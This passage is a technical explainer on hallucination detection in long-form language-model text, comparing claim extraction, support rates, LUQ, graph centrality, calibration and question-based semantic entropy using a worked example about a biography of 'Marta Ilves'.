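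Farquhar and colleagues extracted 150 claims from 21 biographies, or about 7 per biography, while Bouchard and colleagues report about 25 per response. Some of that gap comes from differences in text length, so the table below also gives claims per sentence and words per claim, calculated from the published averages.

| Recipe and text | Claims per passage | Claims per sentence | Words per claim |
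|---|---|---|---|
| *FActScore*, ChatGPT biographies | 34.7 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Bouchard and colleagues, GPT-4o biographies | 24.3 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Bouchard and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash on science and geography | 29.1 | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| Song and colleagues, GPT-4 biographies | – | 2.1 | – |
| Farquhar and colleagues, GPT-4 biographies | 7.1 | – | about 10 |

Farquhar and colleagues give the length of their biographies only in characters, with an average of 442, or 62 per claim. The figure of 10 words per claim assumes six characters per word, including the space. On that assumption, their claims cover about two and a half times as much text as those Bouchard and colleagues extracted from GPT-4o's biographies. The Marta Ilves sentence has 65 characters and 11 words. At these average rates, it would yield one claim with Farquhar and colleagues' method and about three with Bouchard and colleagues',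 so the four claims listed above are a finer split than either method would typically produce.

The worked examples probably explain much of the difference. The prompts from Cheng and colleagues and from Bouchard and colleagues both include a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins, covering his date of birth, nationality, occupations and role in the 1969 Apollo 11 mission, and split it into eight claims. A model given this example will tend to split other sentences as finely, whereas the prompt from Farquhar and colleagues leaves the size of the claims to the model.

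VeriScore's lower count on biographies comes instead from its definition of a claim, which keeps an event together with its details. For example, "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." is a single claim. The same rule would split the Marta Ilves sentence into two claims, one about her birth and one about her studies.

Different papers may use quite different units when they report results "per claim". Bouchard and colleagues note that the units used by Farquhar and colleagues, called "factoids", are coarser than their own, and suggest that an intermediate size might suit methods that turn claims into questions.

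### What finer splitting gains and loses

Suppose Marta Ilves studied at Lund, not Uppsala, and the rest of the sentence is right. Scored as one unit, the sentence is false. Splitting it into two claims gives a true one about her birth and a false one about her studies. If it is split into four, only "Marta Ilves studied at Uppsala" is false, so a reader knows which word to check.

The share of true units rises from 0% to 50% to 75% as the units get smaller, although the text has not changed. The same happens with real passages. When Bouchard and colleagues had a model check GPT-4o's biographies against Wikipedia, it found support for 79% of the claims but only 53% of the sentences. The first figure leaves out subjective claims, so the two are not fully comparable. An accuracy figure for a passage means little unless the reader knows the size of the units.

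Smaller units are also easier to label as true or false. Bouchard and colleagues had both Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o grade samples of 400 sentences and 400 claims from each of four models. Agreement between the two graders (Cohen's kappa) was 0.63 to 0.70 for sentences and 0.78 to 0.84 for claims. A likely reason is that graders have to decide how to label a half-true sentence, while most atomic claims are not half true.

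Checking claims takes more work than checking sentences, because there are more of them and each needs its own check. Extracting the claims also adds a model call for each passage, or one for each sentence in some recipes. With ten resampled passages, Bouchard and colleagues needed about 250 comparisons per prompt for claims and 50 for sentences.

Splitting can also remove a connection between facts. The sentence "Marta Ilves studied chemistry at Uppsala" might be split into "Marta Ilves studied chemistry" and "Marta Ilves studied at Uppsala". If she had studied chemistry at Lund and history at Uppsala, both claims would be true, but the original sentence would be false. Checking the claims separately could not find that error, because neither claim contains it.

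One remedy is to let the claims overlap. The Collins example lists that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, and that he held this role in 1969. If the first two hold and the third fails, the year is wrong. For Marta Ilves, the list could include both "studied chemistry" and "studied chemistry at Uppsala". The drawback is that one mistake can be counted more than once. If Collins had never been the Command Module Pilot, all three claims would be false, and because *FActScore* gives every fact equal weight, the mistake would count three times in the passage's score. Song and colleagues found an extreme case in SAFE's output, which split one statement into the claims that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best, and that it is one of the best in the world.

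Some statements can't be split without losing essential information. Song and colleagues give the example that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent that impeachment should be reserved for serious misconduct, not political disagreements. "The impeachment of Andrew Johnson set a precedent" is short enough to count as atomic, but it leaves out what the precedent was. VeriScore would keep such a statement whole, but then a single wrong detail makes the whole claim fail, just as it does when text is checked sentence by sentence.

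## Counting how many resampled passages support each claim

Once a passage is a list of atomic claims, the most direct check is to count the resampled passages that entail each claim. The *support rate* of a claim c is

$$S(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[r_i \Rightarrow c]$$

where m is the number of resampled passages, $r_i$ is the i-th of them, and the bracketed term equals 1 if $r_i$ entails c and 0 if it doesn't. Bouchard and colleagues call this score claim-response entailment, and several other papers call it self-consistency. Unlike SelfCheckGPT's sentence scores, a high value is a good sign.

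For the Marta Ilves passage, the five resampled passages give these scores:

| Claim | Agree | Contradict | Silent | Support rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was born in Tartu | S1–S5 | – | – | 5/5 = 1.0 |
| She studied chemistry | S1–S5 | – | – | 5/5 = 1.0 |
| She was born in 1931 | S1, S3, S5 | S2, S4 | – | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| She studied at Uppsala | S1, S4 | S2, S5 | S3 | 2/5 = 0.4 |

SelfCheckGPT's prompt version gave the whole sentence a poor score of 0.8. The support rates show that the year and the university are the uncertain details.

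To produce the count, a judge, usually another model, decides whether each passage entails the claim. In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) receives one resampled passage and one claim and answers yes or no. The prompt tells it to use the passage and ignore what it learned in training. Without that instruction, a judge trained on text about where Ilves studied might answer yes for a passage that never mentions it. Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, use a procedure that needs less computation. A keyword search picks the five most relevant claims from a resampled passage, and AlignScore, a model that checks whether one text supports another, compares the claim with those five. The judge can also be an NLI model, in which case the score is often an average of entailment probabilities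 rather than of zeros and ones.

### Passages that do not mention the claim

S3 names no university, and the support rate counts it against Uppsala just as it counts S2, which names Lund. Other rules are possible. If a passages agree with a claim, d contradict it and u do not mention it, then a + d + u = m, and the rules give:

| Rule | Formula | Uppsala (a = 2, d = 2, u = 1) | A detail in no resampled passage |
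|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | a/m | 0.4 | 0 |
| Absence of contradiction | (a + u)/m | 0.6 | 1 |
| Silence left out | a/(a + d) | 0.5 | undefined |
| Silence as half a vote | (a + u/2)/m | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The half-vote rule is a rescaled version of the rule Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) describe in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*. They score each passage 1 if it supports the claim, 0 if it doesn't mention it and −1 if it contradicts it, then average the scores. Uppsala gets 0 on their scale, halfway between −1 and 1.

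Each rule depends on an assumption about why a model omits a fact. Scoring by entailment counts an omission as evidence against the claim, on the assumption that a model will usually state a fact it has learned. This is reasonable for a year of birth, which most biographies include, but it gives a low score to true minor details, such as the name of a thesis supervisor, which might appear in one sample out of ten.

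Scoring a claim by the absence of contradictions counts an omission as agreement. If the original passage credits Ilves with a prize that the model made up, the resampled passages will probably not mention the prize, so the false claim gets a perfect score. Resampled passages often omit made-up details in this way, so the rule seems a poor choice for catching them.

Leaving out passages that don't mention a claim assumes that omissions depend on length, style or chance, not on whether the claim is true. If so, the remaining passages are a fair sample, but there may be only one or two of them, or none. Counting each omission as half a vote treats it as equal evidence for and against the claim, which at least gives every claim a score.

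Another advantage of the entailment rule is that it doesn't have to distinguish contradictions from omissions. Studying at Lund doesn't rule out studying at Uppsala too, so a careful judge might label S2 and S5 as neutral. The score for Uppsala would then rise from 0.6 to 1 under absence of contradiction, and from 0.5 to 1 if neutral samples are excluded. Under entailment it would stay at 0.4.

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* directly tests two of the rules. It used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three datasets: biographies, questions on 38 topics (LongFact), and names and terms from real chatbot conversations (WildHallu). Each answer had 20 resampled versions. Counting passages that don't mention a claim as non-support gave AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.84, while leaving those passages out gave only 0.59 to 0.66. The gap was 17 to 19 points in all nine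 comparisons. Part of it may come from the judging, since the second rule requires a choice between "supported", "refuted" and "not mentioned", and the first requires only a yes or no. Still, a gap this large and consistent suggests that omissions contain information about whether a claim is true.

Support rates also depend on which topics a model happened to choose. The same study divided each answer into five equal parts and found that the average support rate was lowest in the middle. The paper attributes this to models' tendency to open and close with general remarks, such as that a person had a significant impact on their field, which recur across samples. The middle covers particular events, which differ from sample to sample. A vague claim can therefore easily get a high support rate, while a specific one can get a low rate without being false.

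### LUQ and its variants

Zhang and colleagues designed LUQ to give one uncertainty score for a prompt. The calculation compares a sentence s with another response r′ to the same prompt. The result, P(s, r′), is one minus the quantity that SelfCheckGPT's NLI variant averages, so it is entailment's share of the probability that the NLI model gives to entailment and contradiction together. LUQ differs because every response takes a turn as the text under test. If R is the set containing the original passage and n resampled ones, and |r| is the number of sentences in r, then

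$$U = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{r \in R}\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r' \neq r}\frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{s \in r} P(s, r')\right)$$

The score therefore describes how much the model's answers to the prompt vary, and the original passage has no special place in it.

Zhang and colleagues drop the neutral class because, they argue, neutral sentences generally don't affect the factuality of a response. As in SelfCheckGPT's NLI variant, this can make a passage that doesn't address a claim count for or against it on very little evidence.

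They tested LUQ on biographies that averaged between 206 and 307 words, depending on the model, and were sampled at a temperature of 0.7. The table shows the Pearson correlation between each uncertainty score and the biographies' accuracy, as measured by *FActScore*. A more negative correlation is better.

| Model | SelfCheckGPT (NLI) | LUQ | LUQ-pair | LUQ-atomic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −0.531 | −0.604 | −0.613 | −0.635 |
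| GPT-3.5 | −0.651 | −0.713 | −0.728 | −0.756 |
| Yi-34B | −0.703 | −0.738 | −0.761 | −0.796 |
| Tulu-2-70B | −0.756 | −0.776 | −0.805 | −0.836 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | −0.845 | −0.851 | −0.861 | −0.872 |
| Vicuna-33B | −0.668 | −0.718 | −0.729 | −0.757 |

Comparing every response with every other one helped on all six models, though by less than 0.01 for Gemini. LUQ also did better than SelfCheckGPT's NLI variant on a second set of prompts covering 180 diseases. To check the automatic accuracy scores, three people graded 50 of the Yi biographies. The correlation was −0.690 with the human grades and −0.727 with the automatic scores.

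The correlation is weakest for GPT-4, the most accurate model in the test. It declined to answer 13% of the prompts, mostly about obscure people, and the biographies it did write were mostly accurate, leaving few bad ones to detect. Correlations also tend to shrink when the quantities vary less, so the weaker correlation doesn't necessarily mean that disagreement between samples is less informative for better models.

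**LUQ-pair** addresses a weakness of NLI models. In plain LUQ the *premise*, the text that might entail the sentence, is a whole biography. Zhang and colleagues chose a version of DeBERTa trained on MultiNLI, a collection of labelled text pairs, because they considered its format similar: a short sentence to test and a longer premise. They still suspected that long premises made it less accurate. The words that settle where someone studied may be ten out of 250, and the NLI model has to give a single verdict on all 250. LUQ-pair instead compares the sentence with each sentence s′ of the other response and keeps the best result:

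$$P(s, r') = \max_{s' \in r'} P(s, s')$$

The correlations improved by 0.01 to 0.03, but checking a ten-sentence passage against ten others of the same length takes 1,000 comparisons instead of 100.

Taking the maximum can miss support that is spread over several sentences. S3 and S4 both support the statement "Marta Ilves, born in Tartu, studied chemistry", but each splits the evidence between two sentences, neither of which is enough alone. The maximum can also overstate support, because the formula still ignores the neutral class. If an unrelated sentence gets 0.970 for neutral, 0.027 for entailment and 0.003 for contradiction, its score is 0.9, and one such sentence in a long passage is enough to make the claim look well supported.

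**LUQ-atomic** keeps whole passages as premises but uses ChatGPT to split the response under test into atomic facts. It had the best correlation on every model, 0.02 to 0.06 better than plain LUQ. Zhang and colleagues warn that this comparison may be unfair because *FActScore* also uses ChatGPT to split the text before measuring accuracy. They recommend plain LUQ for general use and LUQ-atomic when accuracy matters more than time and the budget covers the extra calls.

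The researchers also varied the sampling settings for three of the models. Raising the temperature strengthened the correlation at first, because responses at a low temperature are too alike to reveal much. Beyond a certain point, raising it further didn't help and sometimes weakened the correlation, perhaps because very diverse responses leave even true sentences unsupported. Drawing more samples strengthened the correlation.

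FactSelfCheck, which Sawczyn and colleagues used to find the wrong birth date in the Kenan Hasagić biography, uses an even more rigid unit. It represents each fact as a *triple* of subject, relation and object, such as (Marta Ilves, born in, Tartu). A collection of triples forms a *knowledge graph*, and the method scores each triple by its consistency with the resampled passages. As in SelfCheckGPT, a low score means greater consistency. The fixed form makes some conflicts easy to see, as when (Marta Ilves, year of birth, 1931) and (Marta Ilves, year of birth, 1934) differ only in the object. But exact matching of triples would miss real agreement when one passage yields "studied at" and another yields "alma mater".

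### Frequency scoring and tied claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, call their version of the count *frequency scoring*. Cherian and colleagues compute the same score from five resampled passages, with values of 1, 0 and −1. Mohri and Hashimoto use it to delete doubtful claims. They set the cut-off on labelled passages so that, with a chosen probability such as 90%, every claim left in a new passage is true. This guarantee holds for any scoring method, and they also ran it with random scores and with scores based on a claim's position in the text. A better score keeps more of the true claims.

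The guarantee requires that no two claims have the same score, so Mohri and Hashimoto add a tiny amount of random noise to the scores. Ties are common with support rates. With five passages, a claim's rate can take only six values, from 0/5 to 5/5. At least five claims in a 25-claim biography must therefore have the same rate, so the rate can't be used to decide which of them to check first.

Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, tried breaking ties by asking the model to rate its confidence in each claim, choosing a phrase on a scale from "No chance (0%)" to "Almost certain (100%)". They combined this rating with the support rate. On their two main datasets, adding the rating raised AUROC in all six tests with five passages, by 0.01 to 0.04. With ten passages, when ties are rarer, AUROC rose in four tests and fell slightly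 in two. On a third dataset, Natural Questions, it fell in all six tests, by up to 0.14.

### Linking claims and passages in a graph

The main proposal of Jiang and colleagues is to use information about which claims appear together. They build a graph in three steps.

1. Generate one passage at temperature 0 and four or nine more at temperature 1.
2. Split five of the passages into claims and merge the lists. A language model goes through them in turn and adds a claim only if no claim already on the list entails it.
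3. Draw a line between a passage and a claim if the passage entails the claim, again according to a language model.

Every line joins a passage to a claim, which makes the graph *bipartite*. A *centrality* measures how important a point is within a graph. The simplest, *degree centrality*, is the number of lines that meet at the point. For a claim, this is the number of passages that entail it, or m times the support rate, so degree centrality and the support rate always rank claims in the same order.

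*Closeness centrality* also takes account of indirect connections. If V is the set of all points in the graph, and d(c, v) is the number of lines on the shortest route from claim c to point v, then in a connected graph

$$C(c) = \frac{|V|-1}{\sum_{v} d(c, v)}$$

(Jiang and colleagues use a version with a correction for graphs that fall into separate pieces.)

The graph for Marta Ilves has six passages, including the original, and eight claims: the four from the original, plus 1934, 1928, Lund and Helsinki. The claim about Tartu is one step from all six passages and two steps from the seven other claims. These 13 distances add up to 20, so its closeness is 13/20 = 0.65. Uppsala is one step from three passages and three steps from the other three. It is two steps from the four claims that share a passage with it and four steps from the remaining three. Its distances add up to 32, so its closeness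 is 0.41. The year 1931 gets 0.43, and the four rival details get 0.34 each.

The formula becomes simpler when at least one claim appears in every passage, as Tartu does here, because no distance from a claim can then exceed four. Let k be the number of other claims that share at least one passage with c. The distances from c add up to a constant minus twice (degree + k), where degree is the number of passages that support c. Closeness therefore ranks claims by degree + k, which is 6 + 7 = 13 for Tartu, 4 + 4 = 8 for 1931, and 3 + 4 = 7 for Uppsala.

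This explains how closeness can separate claims with equal support, but it may also bias scores toward claims from longer passages. If two claims each appear in only one passage, the one from the longer passage will usually share it with more claims and so score better, whether or not it is true.

Jiang and colleagues tested the scores on 100 subjects from each of their two main datasets, the *FActScore* biographies and PopQA, which covers a wider range of subjects. GPT-4-Turbo labelled the claims by comparing them with Wikipedia. The table gives AUROCs.

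| Dataset and model | Support rate, 5 passages | Support rate, 10 passages | Closeness, 5 passages | Closeness, 10 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FActScore*, GPT-3.5 | 0.835 | 0.852 | 0.892 | 0.898 |
| *FActScore*, GPT-4 | 0.812 | 0.839 | 0.843 | 0.855 |
| *FActScore*, Llama 3 70B | 0.801 | 0.829 | 0.857 | 0.867 |
| PopQA, GPT-3.5 | 0.758 | 0.789 | 0.792 | 0.809 |
| PopQA, GPT-4 | 0.744 | 0.771 | 0.786 | 0.800 |
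| PopQA, Llama 3 70B | 0.735 | 0.756 | 0.772 | 0.784 |

Closeness with five passages beat the support rate with ten in every row. Using fewer passages saves less computation than it appears to, because closeness requires splitting several passages into claims and merging the lists, while the support rate requires splitting only the original. Jiang and colleagues attribute closeness's better performance to the position of false claims in the graph. They measured the distances between pairs of claims and found that false claims tend to be further from the others.

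These results call for caution, partly because the claims came from all five of the passages that Jiang and colleagues split, so many were details that a reader of the original passage would never see. Two other centrality measures, betweenness and eigenvector, had lower AUROCs than the support rate in all twelve settings. On Natural Questions, where Jiang and colleagues note that the automatic labels were less reliable, the AUROCs of closeness centrality and the support rate differed by about 0.01 at most. In a later comparison, Bouchard and colleagues found the plain support rate at least as good as more complex claim scores.

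### From claim scores to a passage score

The usual way to score a whole passage is to average the support rates of its claims. For the Marta Ilves passage, this gives (1.0 + 1.0 + 0.6 + 0.4)/4 = 0.75. As with sentence scores, the average can hide an isolated error, because three claims with full support and one with none would also average 0.75.

The average also depends on how the extracting model splits the text into claims. If its list included the overlapping claim "Marta Ilves studied chemistry at Uppsala", which two of the five passages support, the average would fall to 0.68. Adding general claims about her career that all five passages support would raise it.

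Taking the minimum, here 0.4, exposes an isolated doubtful claim, but the result is the same whether a passage has one doubtful claim or twenty. It also penalises length, as taking the highest sentence score does. If each true claim independently has a 5% chance of getting a very low support rate by bad luck, an accurate passage with seven claims has a 30% chance of containing at least one such claim, and one with 25 claims has a 72% chance.

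Averages work fairly well for comparing passages. In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, the rank correlation between a biography's average support rate and its accuracy was 0.72 to 0.80 for three small models. For semantic entropy over whole biographies, it was 0.42 to 0.50. Zhang and colleagues used their passage score, LUQ, to decide which prompts a model should decline. When GPT-3.5 withheld the 15% of its biographies with the highest LUQ scores, the average accuracy of the rest was 75.0%, up from 68.3% for the full set. They advise setting the cut-off separately for each model, because average uncertainty varies widely between models.

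### How well support rates are calibrated

AUROC measures whether true claims tend to rank above false ones, not whether a claim with a support rate of 0.6 has a 60% chance of being true. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, treat the second property separately and call it *calibration*. A score is calibrated if, among all the items that receive 0.8, about 80% are correct. The support rate isn't guaranteed to be calibrated, because it measures how often a model repeats a claim, and a model can consistently repeat a false one.

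A common measure of the shortfall is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It groups claims with similar scores and averages the gap between each group's average score and its share of true claims, weighting each group by its size. Suppose half the claims have a support rate of 1.0 and 90% of them are true, while the other half have a support rate of 0.4 and 30% of them are true. Both gaps are 0.1, so the ECE is 0.1.

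*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* reports errors of about this size for seven models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families. The ECE was 0.10 to 0.14 on biographies, 0.06 to 0.09 on LongFact and 0.09 to 0.13 on WildHallu. A well-calibrated model has an ECE of about 0.01, according to the paper. Larger models were not clearly better calibrated, and the Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters both had an ECE of 0.10 on biographies.

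One confidence score can be better calibrated than another but worse at telling true claims from false ones. On LongFact, the smaller Llama 3 model rated its own confidence in each claim from 0 to 10. These ratings had an ECE of 0.035, compared with 0.085 for support rates, but their AUROC was lower, at 0.67 against 0.77. Combining the two scores can improve both measures. On biographies, the best combination for this model, with weights tuned on separate data, lowered the ECE from 0.100 to 0.041 and raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85.

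Calibration looks better for whole passages than for individual claims. For three small models writing biographies, the expected calibration error was 0.05 to 0.09 for passages' average support rates and 0.10 to 0.14 for the support rates of individual claims. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average. If claims that score 0.9 are true 80% of the time and claims that score 0.3 are true 40% of the time, a passage with one of each has an average score of 0.6, which matches its expected accuracy of 60% even though both claim scores are off.

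Liu and Wu found much larger errors. They had Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B write biographies of 8,541 people and computed support rates from four resampled passages. The average squared gap between the support rates and the share of claims that were true was 0.32 for Llama and 0.31 for Mistral. The square roots are about 0.57 and 0.55, so a typical support rate was off by more than 50 percentage points. Squaring removes the direction of the gaps, so the scores could have been too high or too low. Compared with the other study, Liu and Wu used fewer samples, a different judge of support and an older model to label the claims, any of which could explain part of the difference.

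*Platt scaling* can correct most of the error by using labelled examples to fit an S-shaped curve that converts raw scores into probabilities. When Liu and Wu fitted a curve on 80% of the people and tested it on the rest, the squared error fell below 0.0003, equivalent to a gap of less than two percentage points. A rising curve keeps the claims in the same order, so it improves calibration but not AUROC.

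The correction worked less well for people with little available information. Liu and Wu divided the subjects into 77 overlapping groups by attributes such as nationality, sex and the number of properties recorded in Wikidata, a public database. After Platt scaling, the worst group for both models was people from Europe or the Middle East with fewer than 25 recorded properties. The squared error for this group was still nearly 0.06, a gap of about 24 percentage points. A claim with a support rate of 0.75 can therefore have a different chance of being true if it is about a celebrity rather than a minor official. Adding group membership to the fitted curve reduced the gap in the worst group to 7 or 8 points.

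## Asking reconstructed questions and measuring semantic entropy

Resampled passages sometimes leave out the fact being checked, as S3 does with Marta Ilves's university. *Question reconstruction* avoids this by writing a question that the extracted claim would answer, such as "Which university did Marta Ilves attend?" The model then has to name a university or decline to answer. Farquhar and colleagues based their method for paragraphs on such questions.

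### From a claim to a score

The starting point is the list of claims from the extraction step. Each claim then goes through four steps.

1. A language model reads the passage up to the claim, then the claim itself, and writes three questions that could have led to the claim at that point. A second call produces three more.
2. The model that wrote the passage answers each of the six questions three times. It sees the user's original request, the passage up to that point and the question.
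3. Software adds the original claim to the three answers, groups the four texts by meaning and computes the semantic entropy of the groups.
4. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

In symbols, if $Q_c$ is the set of questions for claim c and $A_q$ is the list of fresh answers to question q, the *claim-level semantic entropy* is

$$SE_{\text{claim}}(c) = \frac{1}{|Q_c|}\sum_{q \in Q_c} SE(A_q, c)$$

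where $SE(A_q, c)$ is the semantic entropy of the answers and the claim taken together. A high score makes the claim suspect. The calculation uses the discrete version of semantic entropy, because GPT-4 did not reveal its token probabilities at the time.

Most of the instructions for writing questions are meant to keep the answer out of the question. Farquhar and colleagues tell the model not to use specific facts from the claim and to avoid yes-or-no questions. They request three questions at a time because a list encourages the model to cover different aspects of the claim. Some lists still missed an obvious aspect, so they make a second call. They also ask for answers in as few words as possible, such as a name or a place, because GPT-4 otherwise gave long, heavily qualified answers.

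Adding the original claim to the answers makes the score depend on the claim being tested. It also helps show when the model has interpreted a question in an unintended way, since the claim will then match none of the answers.

### The method applied to one claim

For example, the claim "Marta Ilves studied at Uppsala" could be checked with two questions, a number chosen here to keep the arithmetic short. The model answers "Which university did she attend?" three times, with Uppsala, Lund and Uppsala. Including the original claim, three texts give Uppsala and one gives Lund, so the shares are 3/4 and 1/4 and the entropy is 0.562 nats. The model answers "In which country did she study?" with Sweden all three times. The claim entails that answer because Uppsala is in Sweden, so all four texts form one group and the entropy is 0. The claim's score is the average of the two entropies, 0.281 nats.

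The question about the country halves the score without providing any evidence about Uppsala. Lund is also in Sweden, so a model that names Uppsala in some samples and Lund in others will still answer "Sweden" every time.

With six questions, this dilution can rank claims in the wrong order. Suppose all the answers to five questions about a claim match it, but the sixth question gets three different answers, none of which matches the claim. The sixth question has an entropy of 1.386, the maximum for four texts, but the claim scores only 1.386/6 = 0.231. A claim that gets one stray answer to each of three questions scores 0.281 and looks worse. Using the highest entropy instead of the average would correct this case, but then a single ambiguous question would be enough to make a true claim look invented.

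The table shows every pattern that three answers can form with the claim, using invented answers to the question about the university.

| Three fresh answers | Group sizes, including the claim | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Uppsala, Uppsala, Uppsala | 4 | 0 |
| Uppsala, Uppsala, Lund | 3, 1 | 0.562 |
| Lund, Lund, Lund | 3, 1 | 0.562 |
| Uppsala, Lund, Lund | 2, 2 | 0.693 |
| Uppsala, Lund, Helsinki | 2, 1, 1 | 1.040 |
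| Lund, Lund, Helsinki | 2, 1, 1 | 1.040 |
| Lund, Helsinki, Turku | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.386 |

Entropy measures how scattered the texts are, regardless of which group the claim belongs to. Suppose the claim is "Uppsala" and entropy is computed over the claim and three answers. Three answers of "Lund" get the same score as two of "Uppsala" and one of "Lund", because both split the four texts three to one. Three answers of "Lund" even get a better score than one of "Uppsala" and two of "Lund", which split the texts evenly. Counting the answers that agree with the claim would give 0 out of 3 for three answers of "Lund" and 2 out of 3 for two of "Uppsala" and one of "Lund".

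A single question can produce only five different entropy values, and which one comes out depends heavily on chance. A model that answers "Uppsala" 60% of the time will give that answer three times in a row in 22% of cases (0.6³), making the entropy 0. Asking several questions about the same detail, or sampling more answers to each question, reduces the role of chance. A better estimate of the entropy can also help. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) uses a Bayesian estimate and draws more samples for harder cases. Its method matched the AUROC of Farquhar and colleagues' estimate with 59% of the samples.

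### Grouping the answers and handling refusals

Two short answers are usually grouped together only if each entails the other. This rule would give a misleading result for the question about the country. "She studied in Sweden" does not entail "She studied at Uppsala", so the claim would form its own group and the entropy would be 0.562 instead of 0.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore use a looser rule for paragraphs: two texts match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. They say this compensates for a weakness in DeBERTa, the NLI model that worked best on their training data, which misses some entailments that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 detect. The looser rule also suits comparisons between a claim and a very short answer. "Marta Ilves was born in Tartu in 1931" entails the answer "Tartu" to a question about her birthplace, but that answer does not entail the year.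 Under the strict rule, a claim with two details would rarely match an answer about only one of them.

The looser rule would also have avoided the false alarm about BSkyB's digital service, where the strict rule separated "1998" from "1 October 1998". But its groups can depend on the order of the texts. Suppose the answers to "Where did she study?" include "Sweden" and "Lund". "Sweden" matches both "Lund" and the claim about Uppsala, but those two do not match each other. If the software compares each new text only with the first member of a group, starting with "Sweden" puts all three together, while starting with the claim leaves "Lund" in its own group.

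Whether two answers mean the same thing can also depend on the question. In a blog post about the method, Farquhar and colleagues describe a case where the grouping step treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent. The difference mattered because the question was which part of the body encephalitis inflames. They strongly recommend checking real examples before using the method in a product.

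Farquhar and colleagues treat refusals separately, setting the entropy to its maximum if more than half of the answers contain "not available", "not provided", "unknown" or "unclear". Without this rule, three answers of "unknown" from GPT-4 would form one group and the original claim another, giving an entropy of 0.562. This is the same entropy as when two answers match the claim and one does not. But if a model names a university in a biography and cannot name one when asked, it has quite possibly made the name up.

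Searching for four phrases is a crude way to find refusals. It misses "I don't know" and wrongly flags "unknown" when that is the correct answer, such as to a question about who wrote an anonymous poem. Farquhar and colleagues added the rule for GPT-4 and did not commonly see such refusals from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral models in their short-answer tests. Anyone using another model would have to check how it declines to answer.

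### The test on GPT-4 biographies

To test the method, Farquhar and colleagues made a dataset called FactualBio. They randomly picked 21 people from WikiBio who have a Wikipedia page but little detailed coverage, and had a 2023 version of GPT-4 write a paragraph about each. They then labelled the 150 extracted claims by hand and found 45 false.

They report AUROC and a measure of their own, *AURAC*, the area under the rejection accuracy curve. If a system withholds the claims with the most suspicious scores, the accuracy of the remaining claims depends on how many it withholds. AURAC averages that accuracy over all possible cut-offs. Unlike AUROC, it depends on how accurate the original text was. Since 70% of the FactualBio claims are true, random scores would give an AURAC of about 0.70, and even a perfect ranking would reach only about 0.95.

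Semantic entropy did better than two baselines on both measures, by what Farquhar and colleagues call a substantial margin. One baseline, called "self-check", shows GPT-4 the preceding text and the claim and asks whether the claim is likely to be true. It is unrelated to SelfCheckGPT and does not compare samples. Its weaker performance suggests that GPT-4 cannot reliably recognise its own false claims when asked.

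The other baseline adapts P(True), the method of asking a model whether its own answer is true. Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-4 a reconstructed question, the fresh answers (presented as brainstormed ideas) and the original answer, and asked it whether the original was true. They repeated this ten times and used the share of "yes" replies as the score. Both methods draw on the same kind of fresh answers, but measuring the spread of the answers evidently made better use of them than asking GPT-4 to weigh them up. The advantage was clearest when the system withheld few claims. Once it withheld the most suspicious 20%, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with P(True).

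The dataset has only 45 false claims and 105 true ones, so an AUROC of 0.75 would have a 95% margin of error of nearly ±0.1 even if the claims were independent. Claims about the same person are not independent, so the true margin is probably wider. The test is good evidence that fresh answers help identify false claims, but it can't show that asking questions works better than resampling passages, because it didn't include SelfCheckGPT or support rates.

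### Why good questions are hard to write

Farquhar and colleagues say the main source of errors in their procedure is the difficulty of writing well-aimed questions. The question about the country where Ilves studied is too broad to test the doubtful detail, so it makes a false claim seem more reliable. Other questions make a true claim seem doubtful.

Bouchard and colleagues illustrate this with the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor." The natural question is "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but Ryan is a comedian, writer, presenter, actress and singer. A model with accurate information about her could answer "comedian", "writer" and "actress". Together with the claim, these answers form groups of two, one and one, with an entropy of 1.040. Confusion about the university could produce the same entropy, although every answer here is correct. Reversing the question does not help, because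 "Who worked as an actor?" has thousands of correct answers.

A question such as "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has only one right answer, but it contains the claim being checked. Bouchard and colleagues consider the check meaningless in that case. That may be slightly too strong, since the model can still answer no, but the question amounts to asking the model whether its own claim is true, as the weaker "self-check" baseline did.

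They solve this by using the whole sentence: "Katherine Ryan was a comedian, writer, presenter, actress and singer." The question can then be "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?", and the only correct answer is the full list. Some newly generated answers will probably omit a profession or two, but the looser grouping rule can still group them with the full list, because the full list entails any shorter one.

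However, larger units can dilute the score. The claim "Marta Ilves was born in Tartu in 1931" produces some questions about the place and some about the year. If the model's answers agree on Tartu but vary on the year, the agreement about the place partly hides the uncertainty about the year, just as the question about the country did. An atomic claim about the year avoids this and is easier to turn into a good question, because a person has only one year of birth. Professions, awards and publications are harder to ask about, since a person can have several of each. How finely to split a passage for this method may therefore depend as much on the kind of fact as on the number of words.

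Bouchard and colleagues found that question-based scores for atomic claims were less accurate than support rates. They read the claims and concluded that many were poorly suited to being turned into questions. Their changes to the original method may also have made the scores less accurate. They wrote one question per claim instead of six, so a single bad question decided the score.

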